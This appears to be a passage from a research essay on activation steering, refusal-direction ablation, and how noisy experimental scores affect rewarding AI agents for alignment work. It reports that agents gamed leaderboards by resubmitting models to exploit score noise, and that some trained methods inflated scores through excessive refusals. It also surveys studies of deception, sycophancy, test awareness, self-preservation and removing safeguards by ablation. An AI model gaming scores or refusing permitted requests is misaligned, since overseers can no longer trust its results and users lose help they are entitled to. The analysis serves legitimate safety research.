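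Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger average effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. The link with effect size may arise partly because Braun and colleagues added the average difference at its natural length, which gives a behaviour like B a smaller push than one like A. But a smaller push can't easily explain why more questions move the wrong way when agreement and d′ are lower.

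These results come from one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models on 38 multiple-choice datasets, using a similar ratio:

SNR = D² / (V₁ + V₂)

D is the distance between the two groups' average activations, and V₁ and V₂ are the groups' total variances over all dimensions. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. In artificial data with a known true direction, estimates of that direction were also more accurate when the ratio was higher.

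One might hope that more data would fix a low ratio. If the two groups are sampled independently with n examples each, the formula given earlier for refusal directions becomes

c ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1 / (n × SNR))

where c is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions. More examples do bring c closer to 1. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that directions estimated from 200 to 500 examples were already nearly identical to one another. For the hardest behaviours, then, the average difference is well estimated but doesn't steer the model reliably.

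All of this evidence is correlational. Brugere and colleagues' defence against refusal ablation provides more direct evidence, because about half of its protection came from reducing a measure equal to d′²/2.

### Fifty behaviours in written answers

Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model writes freely. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in open-ended answers. The behaviours included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and power-seeking, stock characters such as pirates, public figures, and aspects of style such as punctuation. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance.

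| Category | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. They compare steering with prompting rather than with an unsteered model, so the scores aren't effect sizes. The ranking also seems to depend on how they average the scores, because stock characters and style reached the highest peak scores when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength.

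Trait scores rose at low steering strengths, then fell at higher ones as the text became incoherent. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The steering averages appear to include strengths well beyond the best one, so a carefully chosen strength would probably lower both scores less.

Bas and Novak also tested whether behaviours with a larger separation between positive and negative examples were easier to steer, and found a correlation of −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a correlation as strong as the 0.76 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found.

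The studies seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Bas and Novak describe their separation as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, and they didn't divide either by the spread within each group. In the example above, the averages are 5 apart both when d′ is 5 and when it is 1, so an easy behaviour and a hard one can have the same raw distance. Noise also inflates raw distances when there are few examples, which fits Bas and Novak's finding that larger datasets gave smaller differences but better steering.

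The two studies also measured different outcomes. Braun and colleagues measured how far steering moved the log-odds of a single answer token, while Bas and Novak used the final trait score, which also depends on how much of the trait the model would have shown without steering. Together, the results suggest that separation predicts steering only when it is measured relative to the spread. Whether this relative measure also predicts judges' scores of free text still needs to be tested.

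### Sycophancy

One of the largest effects outside refusal is on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3 8B an opinion and asked whether it agreed, then did the same with the opposite opinion. On seven topics the model usually agreed with both, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Adding a difference-in-means direction for disagreement cut agreement on these topics from 93% to about 10%. This drop of about 83 points is close to the 94-point drop in refusals in the same model.

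The edit also made the model less willing to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement fell by 14% on true statements that the model had accepted about 96% of the time. A test with only false or subjective opinions would have missed this side effect.

The size of the effect depended strongly on the topic. Agreement fell by 75% to 92% on opinions where the model had no apparent preference, but by only 20% to 24% on common misconceptions and their corrections. Buchan predicted these differences fairly well by scoring each topic by the lower of the model's two agreement rates, which had a correlation of 0.84 with the effect on 12 new topics.

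Buchan's direction contrasts all disagreement with all agreement, which may explain why it also affects true statements. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Steering along the first moderately changed sycophancy but barely affected genuine agreement. In longer conversations, however, it made Qwen3 30B give in to the user only 0.26 turns earlier on average.

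*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that directions for various roles reduce sycophancy about as well as a direction estimated from sycophantic answers. A large reduction is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents sycophancy specifically.

### Deception

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) steered Llama-3.1 70B in scenarios that gave it an incentive to deceive. The steering directions came either from these scenarios or from others in which the model was prompted to deceive. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication (inventing claims) and for omission (leaving out relevant facts).

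| Deception scored | Source of the direction | Unsteered | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Told to deceive | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| Fabrication | Incentive only | 6.2 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | Told to deceive | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| Omission | Incentive only | 49.7 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

Adding a direction greatly increased both kinds of deception. Subtracting one clearly reduced omission, but fabrication was too rare for its average to fall much. Luikham therefore looked separately at the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated. Subtracting one direction made 97% of these answers honest, and subtracting the other made 86% honest, which would match 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios.

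Steering along six random directions also made an average of 35% of the dishonest answers honest. Some of these answers may have been borderline, and a general disturbance may also have disrupted some lies. The part of the effect specific to the chosen direction is therefore about 50 to 60 percentage points, which is still large but smaller than the raw figures. Stronger steering made the answers less coherent.

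Results are weaker for behaviours other than refusal. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that adding an honesty direction to an AI agent's activations raised the share of honest outcomes from 50.0% to 71.6%. But about a quarter of the cases that had been honest without steering (13 of 48) were no longer honest with it.

*Rift* (2026) describes a direction that distinguishes lies from honest answers very well but doesn't control whether the model lies. Adding it to Qwen2.5 1.5B didn't make the model lie coherently, and subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight attempts. With so few attempts, a true success rate of up to about 30% remains plausible.

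In these results, how well a direction separates the classes is a limited guide to how well it steers. The direction in *Rift* separates the classes well but fails to steer. Luikham's best steering directions came from the last prompt token, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception. Luikham's probe and edits used different layers, so the comparison isn't exact, but a good position for detecting a behaviour may be a poor place to find a direction that changes it.

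### Awareness of being tested

Some models detect when they are being tested and may then behave better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) estimated a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a test or ordinary use. The researchers steered four models towards the test side on 1,000 prompts, and a judge scored how clearly each model showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3.

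Across many layers and strengths, the largest average rise was about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo3 32B, so a typical setting would produce a smaller rise. Qwen3 32B gave irregular results and often produced no text at all. An average rise of 1.5 could mean that most answers mentioned a test, or that half scored 3 and the rest scored 0.

Steering the other way had little visible effect because the behaviour was already almost absent. In the six models that Heidari and colleagues tested without steering, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Strengthening test awareness lowered the model's self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it barely changed the score.

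Prompting can work better than steering for graded behaviours. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model that it wasn't being tested nearly eliminated the marker, and none of the activation edits reduced it as much.

It is also unclear how specific these directions are. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B along directions linked to sycophancy raised test awareness about as much as steering it along directions linked to scheming.

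### Character traits and their side effects

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced an automated way to find directions for character traits. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied it to sycophancy and hallucination in Llama-3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The unsteered models scored between 4% and 34% on these traits. Subtracting a direction brought every score below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% in every case except one, where subtracting the hallucination direction from Llama at full strength reduced it to 40%.

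Adding a trait can have more uniform effects. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that scores for both ends of five personality traits rose steadily with steering strength. At the highest strength, three judges gave inventiveness average scores between 95.5 and 96.8 out of 100. Some traits had little room to rise because training had already made them strong.

Steering failed on other traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classifies traits as steerable, already natural to the model, or intractable. Some failures came from poor estimates of the direction, because a direction taken from a related fine-tuned model could produce a trait that the standard method had failed to extract.

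Tang and colleagues also studied preventative steering, in which developers add the trait's direction while they fine-tune a model on data that would teach the trait, then remove it when the model is in use. This is meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the weights. Without steering, this fine-tuning raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy scores were still 28% to 76% and hallucination scores 70% to 95%.

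The hallucination direction had a larger effect on refusal than on hallucination. The share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama. Much of this drop may reflect restored refusal, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened it. Scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark, barely changed, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the effect on refusal. Each figure comes from a single training run and could change with the seed.

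### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found a direction shared by models with this problem and greatly reduced the misalignment by ablating it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a small set of directions, rather than one, in Qwen2.5 14B. Nadaf extracted them from the model before any harmful fine-tuning, by comparing its activations on the same text under system prompts that described the speaker as reckless and as careful. A judge scored answers for alignment and coherence, and Nadaf counted coherent answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

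Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same length had no effect. On seven of eight standard questions, the steered model was more misaligned than a model fine-tuned on bad advice.

Removing the directions was less effective once a model was misaligned. It cut misaligned answers by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). One possible reason for the limited effect is that Nadaf estimated the directions before fine-tuning, so they may miss changes that fine-tuning introduced.

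Removing them throughout fine-tuning had a much larger effect, lowering the share from 27.7% to 0.0% across three seeds. Removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the edit didn't prevent only the broad problem.

The form of the edit matters here too. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a similar direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They ran each condition once. They attribute the increase to subtracting a fixed amount, which pushes the component below zero, and training then pushes it back up to compensate.

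### Why refusal may come out more cleanly

Several graded behaviours respond to a single direction about as strongly as refusal does, at least on average. Fabrication, for example, rose from 6 to 85 on a 100-point scale. The failures with instructed refusal also show that a yes-or-no outcome doesn't guarantee a large effect.

The starting rate explains part of the difference. Chat models refuse nearly all clearly harmful requests, so ablation can lower the refusal rate by almost 100 percentage points. Most of the graded behaviours here are faults that developers have already tried to train out, so they start near zero and ablation can reduce them only slightly. The largest effects therefore usually come from adding a direction, which doesn't test whether the model normally relies on that direction.

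Most of these experiments also used a different edit, adding or subtracting a fixed multiple of a direction instead of ablating it. Ablation suited the 2024 models because harmless prompts mostly had a component near zero along the refusal direction, but traits such as agreeableness may have no equivalent neutral point. Setting the component to zero could then leave a model with too much or too little of the trait.

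Finally, as the threshold model showed, refusal looks uniform partly because it is scored yes or no. Graded scores make the same kind of variation easier to see. The evidence on graded behaviours is also more limited, since most of these studies tested one model and few repeated the whole procedure.

| Behaviour and edit | Outcome type | Effect | Spread | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
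| Refusal, ablated | Yes or no | 95% to 1% in Llama-3 8B | Refusals fell in every model | 13 | Arditi and colleagues |
| 36 multiple-choice behaviours, added | Log-odds of an answer | Positive on average | 3% to 50% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the dataset | 1 | Braun and colleagues |
| Sycophantic agreement, disagreement added | Yes or no | 93% to about 10% | Much smaller falls on common misconceptions | 1 | Buchan |
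| Fabrication, added | Score from 0 to 100 | 6 to 46 or 85 | Depends on the source of the direction | 1 | Luikham |
| Omission, subtracted | Score from 0 to 100 | 50 to 14 or 17 | Similar for both directions | 1 | Luikham |
| Test awareness, added | Score from 0 to 3 | Rise of 0.2 to 1.5 | Irregular in one model | 4 | Heidari and colleagues |
| Sycophancy and hallucination, subtracted | Trait score in % | 4–34% to below 6% | Coherence collapsed in one of six cases | 3 | Tang and colleagues |
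| Emergent misalignment, added | Graded score with a cut-off | 0% to 45.4% | Above the fine-tuned model on 7 of 8 questions | 1 | Nadaf |
| Emergent misalignment, removed after fine-tuning | Graded score with a cut-off | Cut by 36% | 95% interval of 17% to 52% | 1 | Nadaf |

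## What the case shows about rewarding AI systems for alignment experiments

AI systems now run experiments themselves, and developers can use the results to train those systems or choose between them. This gives the size and steadiness of an effect a practical importance, because a reward based on a noisy result partly rewards luck. The worry about alignment research goes as follows:

1. Developers can train or select an AI system on the results of its experiments.
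2. Noisy results make poor rewards, because the system gets credit for lucky outcomes and loses it for unlucky ones.
3. Alignment experiments have small, noisy effects.
4. Alignment work is therefore harder to reward than capability work.

The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that capability experiments are less noisy.

The closest published arguments focus instead on the difficulty of measuring alignment safely. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so they can train a model, test it and adjust. Alignment researchers can't safely deploy an advanced model to see whether it does something catastrophic, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a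 note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about safe feedback. It suggests that sparse rewards affect both fields more equally.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic about experimental work. He thinks much of it looks like normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating, although it is harder to evaluate than tasks where the aim is to make a number go up.

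If every alignment experiment had an effect as large as refusal ablation, the argument from noise would no longer apply, but the arguments about proxies and safe feedback still would.

### AI systems scored on alignment experiments

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem with a single score. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

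PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work. The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But Anthropic chose the problem partly because it has one objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems are much less neat.

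A study from August 2026 covers more of those problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The score on each benchmark was

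closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which is 0 for no improvement and 1 for a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any of them at its baseline scored zero overall.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. AI systems can evidently make progress on alignment experiments against a numerical score, at least when people have already built a good score. In both studies, though, the score guided a search for methods and did not train the agents. Training them would probably need many more scored experiments.

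The agents also exploited noise in the scores. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts that Chen and colleagues examined, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard by luck. In the April study, some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one.

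Even without cheating, choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. Chen and colleagues note that their best result for a failure is the highest of roughly 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and noise alone gave their scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the best would appear about 10 points better than average.

How much this matters depends on how much the methods really differ. If V_true is the variance of their true scores and V_noise is the variance due to noise, then

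reliability = V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

Reliability is roughly the share of a method's observed advantage that can be expected to recur in a fresh test. With noise of 4 points, reliability is 0.96 if the methods' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.20 if the standard deviation is 2 points. A noisy reward can therefore work well when some methods are much better than others. When the differences are small, a system can still learn from the reward, but only by averaging over many more experiments.

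Chen and colleagues' study shows that the same kind of alignment experiment can give a clear answer to one question and almost none to another. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But when Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' working setup to see which ones helped, the scores were 17.1%, 20.7%, 23.3% and 29.4%, with one run each. Repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these scores did, so the comparison shows almost nothing about which parts helped.

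### How many prompts an effect needs

For a fixed model, the cost of detecting a change in refusals is easy to estimate. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test finds a real effect of the stated size four times out of five, and reports an effect one time in twenty when there is none. With separate prompts before and after the edit, the number needed in each condition is about

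n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the chosen significance level and power.

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Prompts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5 |
| 50% | 31% | 100 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,250 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

The formula doesn't work for the first row, where it gives less than one prompt, so that figure comes from an exact test. Suppose a model refuses all four prompts before an edit and none of four others afterwards. Of the 70 ways to choose which four of the eight responses are refusals, only two put all the refusals in one condition, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Because the unedited model sometimes complies, four prompts per condition give just under 80% power to detect a drop in refusal rate from 95% to 1%, while five give about 97%.

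In the threshold model, a shift of half a standard deviation produces the drop from 50% to 31%. Detecting this drop takes 100 prompts, which is 20 times as many as the drop in Llama-3 8B requires but still an ordinary size for a test set.

Researchers can often use fewer prompts by testing the same ones in both conditions. Suppose refusals fall from 30% to 25% because 10% of prompts change from refusal to compliance and 5% change the other way. About 470 prompts are then enough, compared with 1,250 per condition with separate sets. An AI system can generate and label that many short responses cheaply, so measuring small effects on a finished model is slower but still feasible.

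### Why more prompts don't remove training noise

Most proposals for making models safer involve training, which adds variation between seeds. If a researcher trains R models with one method and tests each on N new prompts, the variance of the average refusal rate is

V = s² / R + p(1 − p) / (R × N)

where s is the standard deviation between training runs and p is the refusal rate. More prompts shrink only the second term. Testing one model from each of two methods on a million prompts would show very precisely how those two models differ, but the difference might disappear with another seed.

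Suppose two training methods give average refusal rates of 30% and 25%, and s is 4 points (an invented value). The table shows how many times a researcher would have to train a model with each method to detect the difference at the same power and significance level.

| Prompts per model | Training runs per method |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23 |
| 1,250 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 10 |

Testing on more than 1,250 prompts reduces the number of runs needed by only about one. An AI system that needed 11 runs for each of 150 methods would have to train 1,650 models instead of 150. At half an hour per model, that would take 825 hours on one processor instead of 75. But a 94-point difference would be obvious after one run of each method, because it is about 17 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

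Research on emergent misalignment suggests how large this noise can be. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, secure code, using two seeds. It scored the models from 0 to 10 for alignment on 240 prompts. Training on insecure code made two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds and three with only one seed. The other seven showed no significant effect.

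| Model | Extra misalignment, first seed | Extra misalignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

These five pairs imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.66 points. Sampling the answers can't explain much of it, because each model gave 720 answers. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, sampling would contribute only about 0.2 points. The estimate is rough because it rests on five models, all of which showed an effect at least once.

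DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest gap between seeds, but its effect was so large that both seeds led to the same conclusion. Retraining the chat models with new seeds presumably wouldn't change the conclusion about refusal ablation either.

Other choices also add noise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that measured rates also depend on the few questions most studies use, the judge and the cut-offs.

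More test questions help when the noise comes from testing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares several learning schedules, which control how fast a model changes during training, to find one that gives better alignment while teaching the narrow task at least as well. The largest advantage shrank steadily as the number of test questions grew, so most of it was probably sampling noise. It is therefore worth checking which kind of noise dominates before adding training runs.

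### Capability experiments are noisy too

The same calculations apply to capability research. Detecting a drop from 30% to 25% takes the same number of prompts whether the score counts refusals or correct answers, and capability researchers also have to account for variation between training seeds. The 164-problem coding test and the repeated training runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, both described earlier, are examples of these two kinds of noise outside alignment.

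Chen and colleagues had trouble measuring capabilities in their own alignment study. They rejected any training method that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions, using 200 to 300 questions for each. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a method could lose 12 points and still pass. They put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points.

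Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, yet every method passed. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. Some methods shared a base model, so these aren't ten independent tests, but chance is still a poor explanation. Comparing the answers question by question would probably have detected some of the drops. The capability cost was harder to establish here than the large gain in honesty.

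Noise can hide a small gain in either field. When Wen and colleagues applied one of their agents' best methods to Anthropic's production training, the score for predicting which answers people find helpful rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. If that score was an accuracy near 70%, detecting such a gain with separate test sets would take about 130,000 examples in each condition, even if training runs didn't vary.

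Many capability tests have answer keys, which avoids the errors that judges make, and large sets of questions are easy to collect. This makes the scores more accurate and easier to obtain, but it doesn't make the effects larger. A few striking examples can't show that capability experiments are generally less noisy than alignment experiments. That would require comparing many typical experiments from both fields.

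### How far the refusal result generalises

Refusal ablation shows that alignment effects are not always small, and some steering experiments on other behaviours have also had large effects. Whether alignment effects are usually small matters more for rewarding AI systems, but is harder to test.

The refusal result is a poor guide to typical effect sizes because it became famous partly for being so large. If researchers ran 1,000 experiments and only the ten largest effects became well known, those ten would look impressive even if the typical effect were close to zero. Selection can also inflate an individual result. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study of emergent misalignment reported a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

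But selection alone can't explain the size of the refusal effect. An effect that looked large mainly because of luck should shrink when other people repeat the experiment, but Reblitz-Richardson's replication still removed every refusal from Qwen2.5 7B. The replications that found weaker effects mostly changed the edit or the prompts, so luck in the original result isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

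Experiments chosen before anyone knew the results would be a fairer guide to typical effects. Chen and colleagues came fairly close with the ten failures they chose for being widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. Their gains of 26% to 96% suggest that large effects are not confined to refusal. However, they picked the models with the most room to improve, and each figure came from a long search, so a typical single experiment would do much worse.

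Ablation also removes a safeguard, whereas alignment research mostly tries to build safeguards. Breaking something is usually easier than making it work, so AI systems might get clear rewards for attacks and only weak ones for defences. But the same experiment can score a defence by how much refusal remains after the edit. When researchers trained models on longer refusals, the improvement was almost as easy to detect as the original effect. The refusal direction can also help build safeguards. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents working on jailbreaks combined safety training with edits to this direction.

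Defences are even harder to score fairly, because one successful edit is enough to show that an attack works, while a defence that survives ten edits may fail against the eleventh. One defence described earlier looked strong until an automated search found a better edit. An AI system rewarded for defending against a fixed edit could learn to stop only that edit, so the reward should also depend on how the defence performs against new attacks, preferably from a system rewarded for finding them.

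A model can also keep its refusals by refusing everything. In one set of runs by Chen and colleagues, agents were scored only on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for acceptable methods. In a separate week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.0 and the best acceptable one got 21.6. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 attempts in that run, 69 of which had increased refusals of harmless requests. A reward for refusal therefore needs a penalty for unnecessary refusals, and measuring those refusals is also noisy.

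The refusal rate also soon stops distinguishing good edits from better ones. If one edit lowers the refusal rate to 2% and another lowers it to 1%, telling them apart takes about 2,300 prompts for each. The first success therefore gets a clear reward, but later improvements get almost none. In the reliability formula, the true differences between edits have become small while some noise remains.

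Researchers could instead score harmful compliance, side effects on other abilities or the log-odds of refusal, all of which can still vary when refusals are near zero. But these scores tend to lose some of the steadiness that made refusal attractive as a reward. Chen and colleagues avoided saturation by accepting only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9. Capability tests also saturate as models improve, so the problem isn't specific to alignment.

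The most serious objection is that a reliable score may measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues had agents reduce prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and scored them on a single benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on a third. Teams scored on a single jailbreak benchmark also found methods that transferred poorly. Their best methods changed three measures that the agents had not seen by an average of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

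The main study's results on unseen tests show that using several benchmarks helps, but a higher score still doesn't always mean safer behaviour. For deception, Chen and colleagues also ran longer simulated conversations and scored the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the error, so moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought no measurable improvement in these conversations.

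Marks (2025) argued in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* for more numerical scoring in alignment auditing, the work of checking models for unwanted behaviour. In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new concepts that can't be compared numerically with old ones. The history of the refusal result gives both views some support. The researchers used a score to choose the direction in each model, but they had turned to directions only after tracing the refusal circuit had taught them little. A reward based on removing refusals would have helped an AI system search for the direction, but perhaps not decide to look for directions.

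Researchers can check a refusal score against harmful compliance, new prompts and stronger attacks because a mistake in these tests does little damage. They can't safely test whether a much more capable model would misuse real power, which is the kind of case that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. More seeds and prompts would make the proxies for such misuse more precise, but wouldn't establish that the proxies predict it.
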